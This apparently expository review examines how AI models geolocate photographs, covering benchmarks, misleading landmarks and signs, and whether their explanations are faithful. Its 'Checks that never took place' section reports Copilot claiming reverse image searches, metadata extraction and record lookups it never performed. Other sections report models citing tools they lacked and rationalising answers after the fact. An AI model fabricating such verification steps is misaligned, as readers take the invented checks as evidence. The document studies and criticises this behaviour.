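A famous building can mislead a model just as a famous name can. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this landmark bias. One of its photographs, from Hangzhou, China, drew the model towards France because it shows a tower resembling the Eiffel Tower.

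They measured the effect by showing a model each photograph in three versions: whole, with the landmark masked, and cropped to the landmark alone. The crop reveals which place the landmark suggests. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the suggested place and the true one, with and without the landmark:

harmfulness = log [ P(true | masked) / P(suggested | masked) ] − log [ P(true | whole) / P(suggested | whole) ]

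A positive harmfulness score means that the landmark shifts the odds away from the correct location. A landmark can influence the model strongly without being harmful. Singapore's Merlion statue had a negative score because it greatly increased the model's confidence in Singapore, which was correct.

Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 photographs in which the landmark both made the place it suggested more probable and had a positive harmfulness score. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the landmark typically made the suggested place about 11 times more probable. But the median harmfulness score was 0.28, so the odds moved against the true place by a factor of only about 1.3. The landmark must therefore typically have made the true place much more probable too, so training a model to ignore landmarks would discard useful evidence.

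They instead trained a model, HoloGeo, to mark several regions of a picture, analyse each one and combine the findings. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as SpotAgent does, and has no search tool. The training rewarded correct answers and attention to several regions, and a second model judged whether the reasoning relied too heavily on one cue. The second model also rejected answers such as "Unknown", so the training discourages admitting ignorance, as SpotAgent's does.

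| Model | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 16.83% | 44.57% |
| HoloGeo | 27.27% | 68.20% |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 30.53% | 67.83% |

HoloGeo improved substantially on these misleading photographs without consulting any outside source. Better weighing of evidence may not be the reason, because the training pictures came from the same two collections as the test pictures, and the model would also have learned geography from them. Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effects on another test of just 237 photographs. Removing the reward for covering several regions lowered accuracy within 25 km from 47.26% to 43.03%, a difference of 10 photographs, while removing the judge made a difference of 3.

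The explanations used in training raise another doubt. The published prompt includes the confirmed location but instructs the annotating models to work it out independently. According to the paper, however, the models had no access to that location. Some explanations may therefore justify a known answer, and a model trained on them could learn to write balanced arguments without getting better at weighing evidence.

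HoloGeo's remaining errors included many photographs from countries that rarely appear in its training data. It often recognised the broad region but could not tell an unfamiliar place from a similar-looking familiar one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model also needs broader geographic knowledge.

### Median errors and near misses

Anthropic's post gives figures for five models. Four are its own, and the fifth is Kimi K3, an open-weights model, which anyone can download. Only selected organisations can use the two Mythos models, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* describes a public model, Claude Fable 5, as very similar to Mythos 5.

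| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

A median error of 37 km across varied photographs from every continent is low for a model without tools. PIGEOTTO, a specialised system that Haas and colleagues built in 2023, had a median error of 383 km on a different sample from the same Flickr collection, though that sample still included photographs that were impossible to locate.

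Even so, Mythos Preview missed by more than 1 km on about three photographs in four. Of its 6,000 answers, roughly 1,420 were within 1 km, 1,580 were between 1 and 37 km away, and 3,000 were further off. Many answers in the middle group probably had the right city or district but the wrong street. That may be accurate enough for a guessing game, but not for an investigator who needs to find a particular building.

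Kimi K3 matched Sonnet 5 on median error but placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km, so two models with the same median can differ in usefulness. Neither figure measures the size of the worst misses, such as Sonnet 5's 11,300 km, or how often a model chose the wrong namesake, which Anthropic did not count.

### The "superhuman" comparison

Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human results for its own pictures, so it used figures from Haas and colleagues, who recorded 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Players' median errors were 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01% of players), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Both Mythos models had lower median errors than the Champion Division,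 and Opus 5 was roughly level with the Master Division.

The players were doing a different task. As Anthropic acknowledges, the players saw Street View scenes instead of Flickr photographs, and they could look around and move along the road. Moving should have helped them, but other differences favoured the models. People often photograph landmarks and busy places, while a Street View scene may show an empty road. The matches also get harder with every round, which raised the error of PIGEON, the system Haas and colleagues entered in them, above its usual 44 km.

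Players are under time pressure, and the scoring gives them little reason to be more precise. Haas and colleagues worked out that an error of *x* km earns about 5,000 × e^(−*x*/1492.7) points, so a guess 40 km off still earns about 4,870 out of 5,000.

These differences don't all bias the comparison in the same direction, so it cannot show how much better the models are than people, or whether they would still win on the same pictures. In a direct contest, PIGEON played the same rounds as its human opponents, outperformed the Champion Division and won all six games against a leading professional. Machines had therefore surpassed top players at GeoGuessr itself by 2023. For investigative work, a more relevant comparison would give human experts the same photographs along with their usual maps and search engines. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, responded to the "superhuman" claim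 with its own tests on unpublished photographs.

### Knowledge and verification

None of the models in Anthropic's test could check an answer against outside evidence, yet the median error was 181 km for Opus 5 and 37 km for Mythos Preview. A lack of verification cannot explain this difference, because it applied equally to both. Mythos 5's correct answer of Cape Town and Sonnet 5's answer of Wellington were also both unverified.

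Anthropic writes that the improvement "seems to stem from" better world knowledge and vision, but it reports no experiment that separates the two. One could ask Sonnet 5, in text alone, whether Cape Town has a pub called the Stags Head. If it answered yes, it had the knowledge but had failed to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test that used descriptions of scientists. Each description fitted two people except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Models often chose the wrong person even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

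Verification could still have corrected the Stags Head errors. A map search for pubs of that name might have found the one in Cape Town even if the model didn't remember it, and search tools improved SpotAgent's published results on shopfronts. Missing knowledge and missing verification are both causes of such errors, since fixing either could prevent them. Better knowledge makes the first guess more reliable, but it doesn't show the user which guesses are still wrong.

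Anthropic published two other examples. In one, a model first guessed that a pub was in Sydney, then read part of a sign as "M... TA...". It recalled the Mitre Tavern in Melbourne, compared the cream walls and gabled roof with its memory of that building, and gave a location within about 50 metres of the correct one. In the other, a model saw carved doorways, an English sign and an old pickup truck and answered Stone Town in Zanzibar, which is famous for its doors. The street was in Mombasa, Kenya, 239 km away, where all three clues fit equally well. Both answers named a specific place and listed several matching details, so a user could not have told from the explanations which one was right.

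## A "Venice Beach" shirt in Valencia: the Tow Center's test

Anthropic's models could not look anything up, but the chatbots that journalists and readers use can usually search the web. In August 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven of these chatbots on news photographs. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) gives the results, and NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) names the investigators as Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar.

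The test covered Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking). Newer models have since superseded all of them, so the error rates apply only to the systems available in 2025. The ten pictures, all by agency photojournalists, showed the kinds of events that often attract misinformation. The investigators asked each system whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when it was taken. A fact-checker could answer these questions fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of the picture.

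Of 280 queries, 14 produced the right location, date and photographer. The total works out to four queries for each system and picture, probably because the investigators used both downloads and screenshots, with and without extended research modes. GPT-5 got all three details right just over a quarter of the time. If every system had 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six systems together gave about 3.

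The 5% success rate understates how well the chatbots located the pictures, because an answer with the right place and the wrong photographer counted as a failure. They did best on location, followed by date and then photographer.

### Two readings of one flood

One photograph, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity noted a white number plate with part of a blue European Union band, stucco buildings with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. It searched using these cues and identified the Valencia floods, then the date and the photographer. Perplexity's Pro Search got only this one of the ten pictures right.

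Grok's Deep Research mode picked up many of the same cues but gave too much weight to a shirt reading "Venice Beach". It narrowed its search to Venice Beach, California, and Venice, Italy. Since the other cues suggested Europe, it answered Italy, about 1,230 km from Valencia.

A matrix of the kind Heuer recommends shows which cues could have distinguished the three places. Its ratings are illustrative and based on general knowledge.

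| Cue | Valencia | Venice, Italy | Venice Beach, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Venice Beach" shirt | Possible | Possible | Somewhat more likely |
| Plate with a blue EU band | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Stucco with stone or brick trim | Fits | Fits | Possible |
| Muddy brown floodwater | Fits | Unlikely | Possible |
| Cars piled up in the street | Fits | Very unlikely in the old city | Possible |

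The shirt doesn't help distinguish Valencia from Venice, since a souvenir of a Californian beach is about equally likely in either city. The plate rules out only California. The water and the cars are good evidence against Grok's answer, because Venice's floods are usually high tides from the lagoon and its old city has no car traffic.

Perplexity's inference from the license plate was also weak, since several EU countries use white plates with black characters and a blue band. Its search helped more, by finding news coverage of a specific flood that matched the scene.

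### How the error carries forward

A search that starts from a wrong reading can go wrong even if every later step works properly:

1. Grok reads the shirt correctly but treats the words as a clue to where the wearer is standing.
2. This leaves two candidates, neither of them in Spain.
3. The European cues rule out California, which makes Italy look confirmed, although the same cues fit Valencia.
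4. A search for floods in Venice finds plenty of material, because the city floods often. The results have no reason to mention Valencia.
5. A search for the date and photographer then looks among pictures of the wrong flood.

The Tow Center saw errors compound this way across its test. Systems that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too. To recover, Grok would have needed to search without the word "Venice", for example for muddy floods that had piled up cars in southern Europe.

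*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how one wrong detail in a query affects the final answers of text agents using simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Gurram intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one detail with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The agent received the result for Manchester and carried on. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one altered run and one unaltered run, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the tools ran without errors, the rise was 44.7 percentage points.

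The starting error rate was high partly because the prompt did not tell the agents what inputs each tool expected. But the agents also had an advantage over Grok, because an agent that had asked about London could notice that the reply was about Manchester, whereas results about Venice would match Grok's own query.

### Searching with a description

Reverse image search tools such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for matches. For the Valencia photograph, Google's tool found news articles that had published it, many with a clear credit. Most of the chatbots instead seemed to describe the picture in words and search for the description.

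This led o4-mini-high to confuse two damaged kitchens. Sergey Ponomarev photographed one in Azgour, Morocco, after the September 2023 earthquake. The chatbot identified his picture as one from the early weeks of Russia's war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian photograph shows a kitchen in Kharkiv, more than 4,000 km away, after shelling. Both pictures fit the description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen".

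If 500 pictures online fit a description equally well, a search that returns one of them has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the right one. The returned picture's caption will still give a definite place and date, so the model can output a wrong location from a genuine source. A reader who opens that source will find a picture that fits the description.

Failing to find a match can also mislead. GPT-5 said a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza was AI-generated, partly because "a thorough reverse search" had not found it in news outlets. A missing match is evidence of a fake only if the search would probably have found a real photograph, and GPT-5 found no match for this one even though it had been in the news. Every system called at least one of the ten genuine photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six.

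GPT-5 occasionally seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave correct links to pages containing the picture. CJR attributes part of GPT-5's better score to these searches.

A good image match helps only if the model uses it. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. An image search by Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, returned strong evidence for the park. The model rejected it because the buildings looked like Chicago, searched again with a cropped picture, and answered Chicago. Grok had relied on a poor cue from the picture, whereas Qwen put its impression of the buildings ahead of a good search result.

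They then trained the model to mark which search results were useful, with a reward that was zero if it marked all of them. Removing this reward lowered accuracy within 25 km on Im2GPS3k from 45.4% to 43.6%. The finished agent reached 48.3%, compared with 42.5% for a version trained to answer without tools. But within 750 km the agent was slightly worse, at 73.5% against 74.8%. As with SpotAgent, the tools helped more with pinpointing a place than with finding the right part of the world.

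### Signs that name the wrong place

The shirt is a single example, but *SIGNPOST-Bench* tests misleading text in 5,111 scenes. Li, Liu and colleagues took the scenes from two Flickr collections and from Google and Baidu street imagery. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose up to three pieces of text in each scene and write the replacements. They reviewed 120 edited images and found the new text fully readable in 105 and partly readable in the rest.

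The 20 models came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and xAI. They had to give coordinates directly, without written reasoning. Comparing each edited scene with the copy that had its text erased isolates the effect of the new words:

| New text | Average change in distance error |
|---|---|
| Suits the real location | 379 km smaller |
| Unrelated wording | 959 km larger |
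| Conflicting place name | 1,577 km larger |

The unrelated wording did so much harm probably because the instructions asked for a different language or script, which can itself suggest another country.

The conflicting name moved answers towards the false place by an average of 343 to 1,926 km, depending on the model, but the median movement was under 30 km for 16 of the 20 models. In one of the large shifts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was within 2 km of the true location when the text in the scene was erased, but answered Marseille, 9,575 km away, when the text was a welcome to the port of Marseille. Nine other models also gave locations within 50 km of that city.

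Depending on the model, 14% to 36% of answers on the harder Flickr collection fell within 50 km of the false place, compared with 1% to 15% on Google street imagery. Press photographs are probably more like the Flickr pictures. Grok 4, which is newer than the Grok model the Tow Center tested, had the highest rate on the Flickr collection.

Larger models were not always more resistant to misleading text. Li, Liu and colleagues scored answers on a scale where a perfect location earns 100 and an error of 138 km earns 50. On the original pictures, the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 42.8 and a smaller one scored 38.9. When the text named the wrong place, the largest model scored 25.5 and the smaller one 29.0.

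These forged signs differ from the shirt in Valencia. A real street sign reading "Rue de Rivoli" would be strong evidence for Paris, so following a forged one is an understandable mistake. Nobody had altered the shirt, but it was weak evidence of location because people travel with their clothes. Text is better evidence when it appears on something that usually stays in one place or one city, such as a street sign or a city bus, than when it appears on a lorry or a souvenir. Most of the models in the Tow Center's test used text well when they read out-of-focus signs at a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location.

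*SIGNPOST-Bench* has no separate results for text on clothes or vehicles, but it includes a similar example. In a scene from Virginia, the edit replaced "BEKINS" (a removals company) and "ISUZU" (a vehicle maker) with "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". Gemini 2.5 Flash's output mentioned the American houses and right-hand traffic but followed the text and gave Sydney as the location. With a warning about such conflicts in the prompt, its answer was within 6 km of the correct location.

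The warning did not work reliably. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 49.0% of conflicts across the test, up from 14.2%, but its median error grew from 559 to 707 km. GPT-4o-mini detected fewer conflicts, 19.3% instead of 32.8%, yet its median error fell from 4,281 to 3,568 km. These two older models could detect a conflict without resolving it correctly. *GeoContext* tests another source of misleading text, the user's question.

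### Checks that never took place

Copilot gave the most elaborate wrong answer in the Tow Center's test. Asked about a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, it said it had:

- extracted the metadata that cameras store in image files, although the investigators had uploaded a screenshot without any;
- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex;
- modelled the sun's position and used Shadow Finder, a tool from Bellingcat that narrows down locations from shadows;
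- searched US Copyright Office records to confirm the photographer.

It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. CJR describes such provenance reports as entirely fake, with invented tools, coordinates and sources.

A fabricated check is worse for a reader than no check, because the reader treats it as evidence. A real reverse image search can contradict the answer, but a model can always invent one that agrees. Suppose a reader thinks Copilot's answer has a 50% chance of being right, and that a reverse image search would support a correct location 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. A report of one supporting search multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the reader's confidence to 90%. Three supporting searches, if the reader treats them as independent, raise it to 99.9%. If Copilot invented the searches, the answer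 still has only a 50% chance of being right.

The invented report also discourages readers from checking the answer. They might try a reverse image search if Copilot had only guessed Moscow, but they have little reason to if they believe it has already run three.

An experiment suggests that people seldom check a chatbot's citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, and some of those citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. They could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over it, whereas Copilot's reader would have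 had to repeat the searches.

Explanations can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied more on an AI's answer when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often the answers people accepted were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. That share was lowest among people who saw arguments both for and against an answer.

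The Tow Center caught systems misreporting their methods several times but did not measure how often this happened. In Gurram's simulations, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the program accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same response, so a run could end before the tool had started. A log kept by the software would show such cases, but a model's own account may not. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found chatbots claiming to have run code or opened links when they had not. Some users challenged these claims, but others did not. A model's written explanation may also be a justification added after the answer, as *GeoRC* found.

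### Later errors

In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims it was investigating. It used three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and identified 39 major errors in five months. Many involved AI-generated images, but some were about location. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton, England. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a traffic jam in Armenia for the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

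Grok and ChatGPT both said that a video of a fire in Glasgow, Scotland, showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said that the video matched footage from the Israeli outlet N12 and supplied a date and a street name. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* describes an actual match, which fact-checkers found by tracing the clip to a video that the BBC had also used. They located the scene near Glasgow Central Station by comparing details with other images and reports.

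Asking a second chatbot is a weak check because both can make the same mistake. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reports another case in which Grok and Mistral's Le Chat both misidentified a photograph from Gaza. Le Chat placed it in Yemen.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then some chatbots were giving corrected answers that cited Full Fact's published articles. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and pointed out that some prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images or videos. A model that could not open such a link would have had to answer without seeing the image or video. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the error rate cannot be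 calculated from the 39 errors.

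## Explanations that do not match the picture: GeoRC

Copilot's invented report of image searches was an extreme case of a common problem. When a model lists its evidence for a location, a reader can check whether each item is in the picture, but not whether the model would have answered differently without that item.

*GeoRC*, which Mohit Talreja and colleagues at Georgia Tech published in 2026, compares models' explanations with those of three leading GeoGuessr players, all co-authors of the paper. Radu Casapu is the 2025 world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam rank in the top 0.01% of players. They wrote 800 reasoning chains for 500 Street View scenes. All three wrote chains for the same 150 scenes, so their explanations can also be compared with each other.

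An article from Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Casapu locates a photograph of a road, using each cue to rule out some of the remaining places. A white house with a red roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus narrow this to northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly answers Galicia.

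The instructions asked players, for example, to describe a bollard's shape and name the countries that use it, because a reader can verify a description more easily than a bare statement that the bollard is Austrian. Players were also asked to say when a cue was weak and how far the evidence narrowed the location, even if only to "any tropical island".

### How the scoring works

A language model, Qwen3-4B, acts as the judge. It receives one statement from a model's chain together with an expert's whole chain, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the statement matches any of the expert's points. The average over all the model's statements is the precision. Recall is the reverse, the average score of the expert's points when the judge compares each with the model's chain. F1 combines the two:

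F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert locates a Brazilian road from its double yellow centre line, square concrete poles and white kerbs, and a model makes five statements about the same scene. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model's statement | In the picture? | Useful? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double yellow centre line | Yes | Yes | 90 |
| Concrete poles | Yes | Yes | 60 |
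| Blue sky | Yes | No | 0 |
| Sign in Portuguese | No | Would be | 0 |
| Deep red soil | Yes | Yes | 0 |

Precision is 30. If the expert's three points score 90, 60 and 0 against the model's, recall is 50 and F1 is 37.5. The soil scores 0 because the expert did not mention it, so a good cue that the expert left out lowers the model's score as much as an invented sign does.

The judge does not receive the photograph. Talreja and colleagues also tried a judge that did, expecting it to catch invented details, but its scores correlated less strongly with human graders' scores (0.50) than the text-only judge's did (0.69).

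### What the scores show

The table gives each source's average scores and how often it named the right country. Each F1 figure is the average of the individual chains' F1 scores, so it differs from an F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Source of the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0% to 97.3% |
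| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Text model given the location but no picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | Not applicable |

Among the commercial models, higher country accuracy did not come with better explanations. GPT-4.1 had the lowest country accuracy and the highest F1, although its F1 lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to matter.

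The experts almost always named the right country, but their reasoning chains matched each other with an F1 of only 56.7, because two people can identify Brazil from different cues. That makes 56.7 a fairer baseline for GPT-4.1 than 100, and the model scored 13 points below it.

Some of the 13 points may come from experts' knowledge of the game. They sometimes cited the Street View car, the camera quality or which roads Google has covered, and they occasionally used a compass that the models did not have. Players who have learned the same tricks tend to mention the same things. The models' prompt suggested ordinary cues such as lane markings, soil and bollards, but none of these game-specific ones.

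Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the experts mostly in recall, which was 27 points lower than theirs, while its precision was close. The experts' precision of 55 and recall of 65 would swap if each pair of players swapped roles, but Gemini 3 Pro would still trail them by more on recall than on precision. Its chains left out much of what the experts used, which is a different fault from making things up.

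The judge's scores are also uncertain. On a typical chain, its score differed from the human graders' by about 12 points, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts. Such errors mostly cancel out over 800 chains, and the judge was neither too generous nor too harsh on average. But that average combined chains from experts, models and the text model that was given no picture, so the judge could still favour one kind of writing over another.

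The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is harder to explain away. Its chains scored only 4 points higher than those of a text model that was given the city and country and invented the scenery. Talreja and colleagues infer that such models extract very little from the image. However, Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country for 64.4% of the scenes, which come from a game covering more than 100 countries. It could not have done that without using the image. Visual information therefore influenced its answers but was missing from most of its explanations.

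The comparison is not quite even, because the text model was given the true location and could describe what is typical there, while Qwen3-VL-8B often guessed the wrong country. Similar scores therefore do not prove that Qwen3-VL-8B used as little information from the scene as the text model did.

### Kinds of error

One common error is to attribute a widespread feature to a single country. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the standard German design and answered Germany, but the scene was in Czechia. GPT-5's output described banana plants, cassava and a small satellite dish as typical of the Philippines, but the scene was in Indonesia. As with the barber's shop in Springfield, the output can describe a cue correctly without accounting for the other places where it occurs.

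The F1 score can miss this error. Under *GeoRC*'s guidelines for human graders, two chains agree if both mention white lines at the road's edge, even if one chain links the lines to Africa and the other to the Middle East.

Other statements describe things that are not in the picture. The paper's abstract lists "phantom writing, imagined infrastructure, misidentified flora". In a scene from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial complex as a sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt.

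Explanations from several models also included claims of having used Google Maps, Street View or Google Earth, although none of the models had any tools. For a photograph taken in Australia, Qwen3-VL generated an explanation that cited an examination of Google Earth and placed the scene in New Zealand's Canterbury region, "specifically around Featherston". Featherston is in the North Island, outside Canterbury, which is in the South Island.

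Some statements are true but do not help identify the location. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia. It had the right country, but such a sky is consistent with almost any location.

The models also left out small details that the experts relied on. One expert recognised Panama from yellow and black stripes at the ends of a bridge. Another identified Norway partly from the long dashes at the edge of the road, since Sweden uses short ones.

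To test whether image size mattered, the researchers gave Gemma 3 the same photographs at 2880 × 1546 pixels and at 256 × 256. In one example, its answer changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv, Ukraine. In another, it changed from Vermont to the Cotswolds in England. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens. In the first, Gemma 3 cited overhead power lines at both sizes. At full size, it described them as common in rural North America and less prevalent in some other parts of the world. At the smaller size, it called them "a significant clue" and answered Ukraine. Since Gemma 3 used the power lines to support both answers, they did little to distinguish between the two locations.

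### Whether the answer comes first

Talreja and colleagues think the models choose a location first and then produce reasons for it. They observed that low-scoring chains tend to start with a conclusion and rationalize it in later steps. A language model generates its output in order, so reasons that follow the location cannot have influenced it. But the prompt asked for a location and then the evidence, which may have encouraged that order. Models such as GPT-5 can also generate hidden reasoning before the visible text, which *GeoRC* does not score.

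James Hays, one of the researchers, made a different argument to Georgia Tech. When a model invents a geographic feature, he asked, "why is it so often consistent with the correct guess?" He believes the model recognises Italy implicitly, for many reasons, and then looks for evidence to support that answer.

His argument depends on the model's answer being correct. In the Egyptian sugar plant example, the model might have misidentified the factory and concluded that it was in Egypt, or it might have guessed Egypt first and then found a factory to match. If the answer is correct, the first explanation requires an invented feature to have pointed to the true country by luck.

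The Gemini 2.5 Pro output that describes a Google Maps search is a better example. It also identifies blurred marks on a bus stop as Cyrillic letters from the name of Zolotonosha, a Ukrainian city. The scene was in Ukraine, but the search could not have taken place and the lettering was doubtful at best, so something else in the picture probably produced the answer.

One example is weak evidence, and Hays's observation comes from experts reading the chains, not from a count. A stronger test would compare accuracy in chains with and without invented details. If models were equally accurate in both, the invented details would be unlikely to be the source of their answers. A model may also detect a real pattern in the architecture or landscape but describe it badly, which would be a less serious failure.

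In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B for the five most likely countries and requested a justification only in a later message, so the reasons certainly came after the answer. The model ranked the United States first for a Canadian street, citing suburban homes and a fire hydrant. It also ranked the United States first for an American street, citing a fire hydrant and utility poles. Canada also has fire hydrants, and a reader could not have told from the justifications which answer was wrong.

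The experts' chains may also contain some rationalisation. The researchers asked the players to follow their actual thought process, but nobody can confirm that they did. The researchers leave the players' tacit knowledge for future work. Casapu told Georgia Tech that writing down his reasons helped him see why he makes his guesses, which suggests that he had not always known.

### Changing the picture

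Comparing a model's explanation with an expert's can't show what caused the model's answer. A more direct test is to remove the cited cue from the photograph and ask again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this for general questions about pictures. Their program extracts the visual concepts from a model's explanation, edits them in the image, and checks whether the answer and explanation change to match. Across 120 examples and several models, they found substantial gaps between the reasons the models gave and the features that affected their answers.

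The method's results can be hard to interpret in geolocation. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes software that edits photographs to stop models from locating them. In one example, a model's explanation relied mainly on a group of luxury shops, including Tiffany & Co. After the researchers removed the Tiffany façade, the model gave the same location but cited other cues. The façade might have been irrelevant, or the scene might have contained enough evidence without it.

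In *GeoAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked utility poles, text and shops in the same way, and their model kept inferring locations from the remaining cues. They present this as robustness, but the result would be the same if the masked items had never affected its predictions.

*GeoCloak* got a clearer result by adding a cue, a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí. The model changed its explanation and moved its answer to Coral Gables, Florida. Because the cue affected both, it would be wrong to dismiss every explanation as unrelated to the answer.

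Measuring probabilities, as Zhou and colleagues did with landmarks, can reveal an influence too small to change the final answer. If removing the Tiffany façade had cut the model's confidence from 95% to 60%, the façade would have mattered even though the answer stayed the same.

Work on other visual tasks suggests that the problem extends beyond maps. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tests models on pairs of pictures with several differences. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting differences, but only 58.3% for keeping its reasoning faithful to them. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) used other models to find reasoning steps that misdescribed an image, then had the original model rewrite them. The reasoning became more faithful, while final-answer accuracy held steady, as one would expect if many of the faulty descriptions had not been determining the answers. That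 explanation would also fit with *GeoContext*, where an evidence checklist changed nothing.

### Rewarding evidence that is in the picture

If explanations don't match the picture because training rewards only the answer, a developer can reward the explanation too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recognition through Reasoning*. They trained GLOBE, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 33,000 social media photographs, with rewards for accuracy, locatability (whether a photograph contains enough information to place it) and visual grounding.

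The grounding reward is the share of things named in the model's explanation that also appear in a reference list:

grounding reward = number of named things with a match / number of things named

The list combines objects that image-segmentation software detects in the photograph with objects mentioned in a reference explanation written by a larger model. An object that the reference explanation mentions by mistake can therefore count as grounded.

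One published training example shows how little the reward checks. The photograph shows an American football stadium with a scoreboard reading "Ohio State" and "Michigan". According to the reference explanation, the mention of Ohio State makes Columbus, Ohio, highly likely. But the scoreboard also names Michigan, whose home stadium is in Ann Arbor. The crowd is wearing red, which is Ohio State's colour and not Michigan's, but this is described there only as a sign of team spirit. The listed objects are the stadium, the scoreboard and the seating, so a model could name all three, misread the scoreboard, and still receive full marks for grounding.

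Accuracy did improve. On Im2GPS3k, GLOBE placed 40.18% of photographs within 25 km, compared with 32.53% for the model before training. Li and colleagues also trained versions with different combinations of rewards and tested them on 12,000 photographs of their own:

| Rewards used in training | Right city | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.21% | 78.28% |
| Grounding | 48.80% | 83.65% |
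| Accuracy | 50.27% | 87.31% |
| Accuracy and grounding | 50.47% | 87.15% |
| Accuracy and locatability | 51.68% | 87.62% |
| All three | 53.16% | 88.54% |

Training on grounding alone raised city accuracy by more than 11 points, so learning to mention the right objects may help a model find the place. When training also rewarded accuracy, grounding added 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Even that small gain from grounding is doubtful. The published formula for the locatability reward depends only on the photograph, so all answers to one photograph receive the same amount. The training method, like SpotAgent's, measures each answer against the group's average, so this shared amount cancels out. Adding the locatability reward should therefore have changed nothing, yet city accuracy rose by 1.4 points in one comparison and 2.7 in another. Either the code differs from the formula, or differences of this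 size arise by chance between training runs. If they arise by chance, the gain from grounding could also be due to chance.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether GLOBE's explanations became better grounded. They describe them as more visually grounded and support this with examples.

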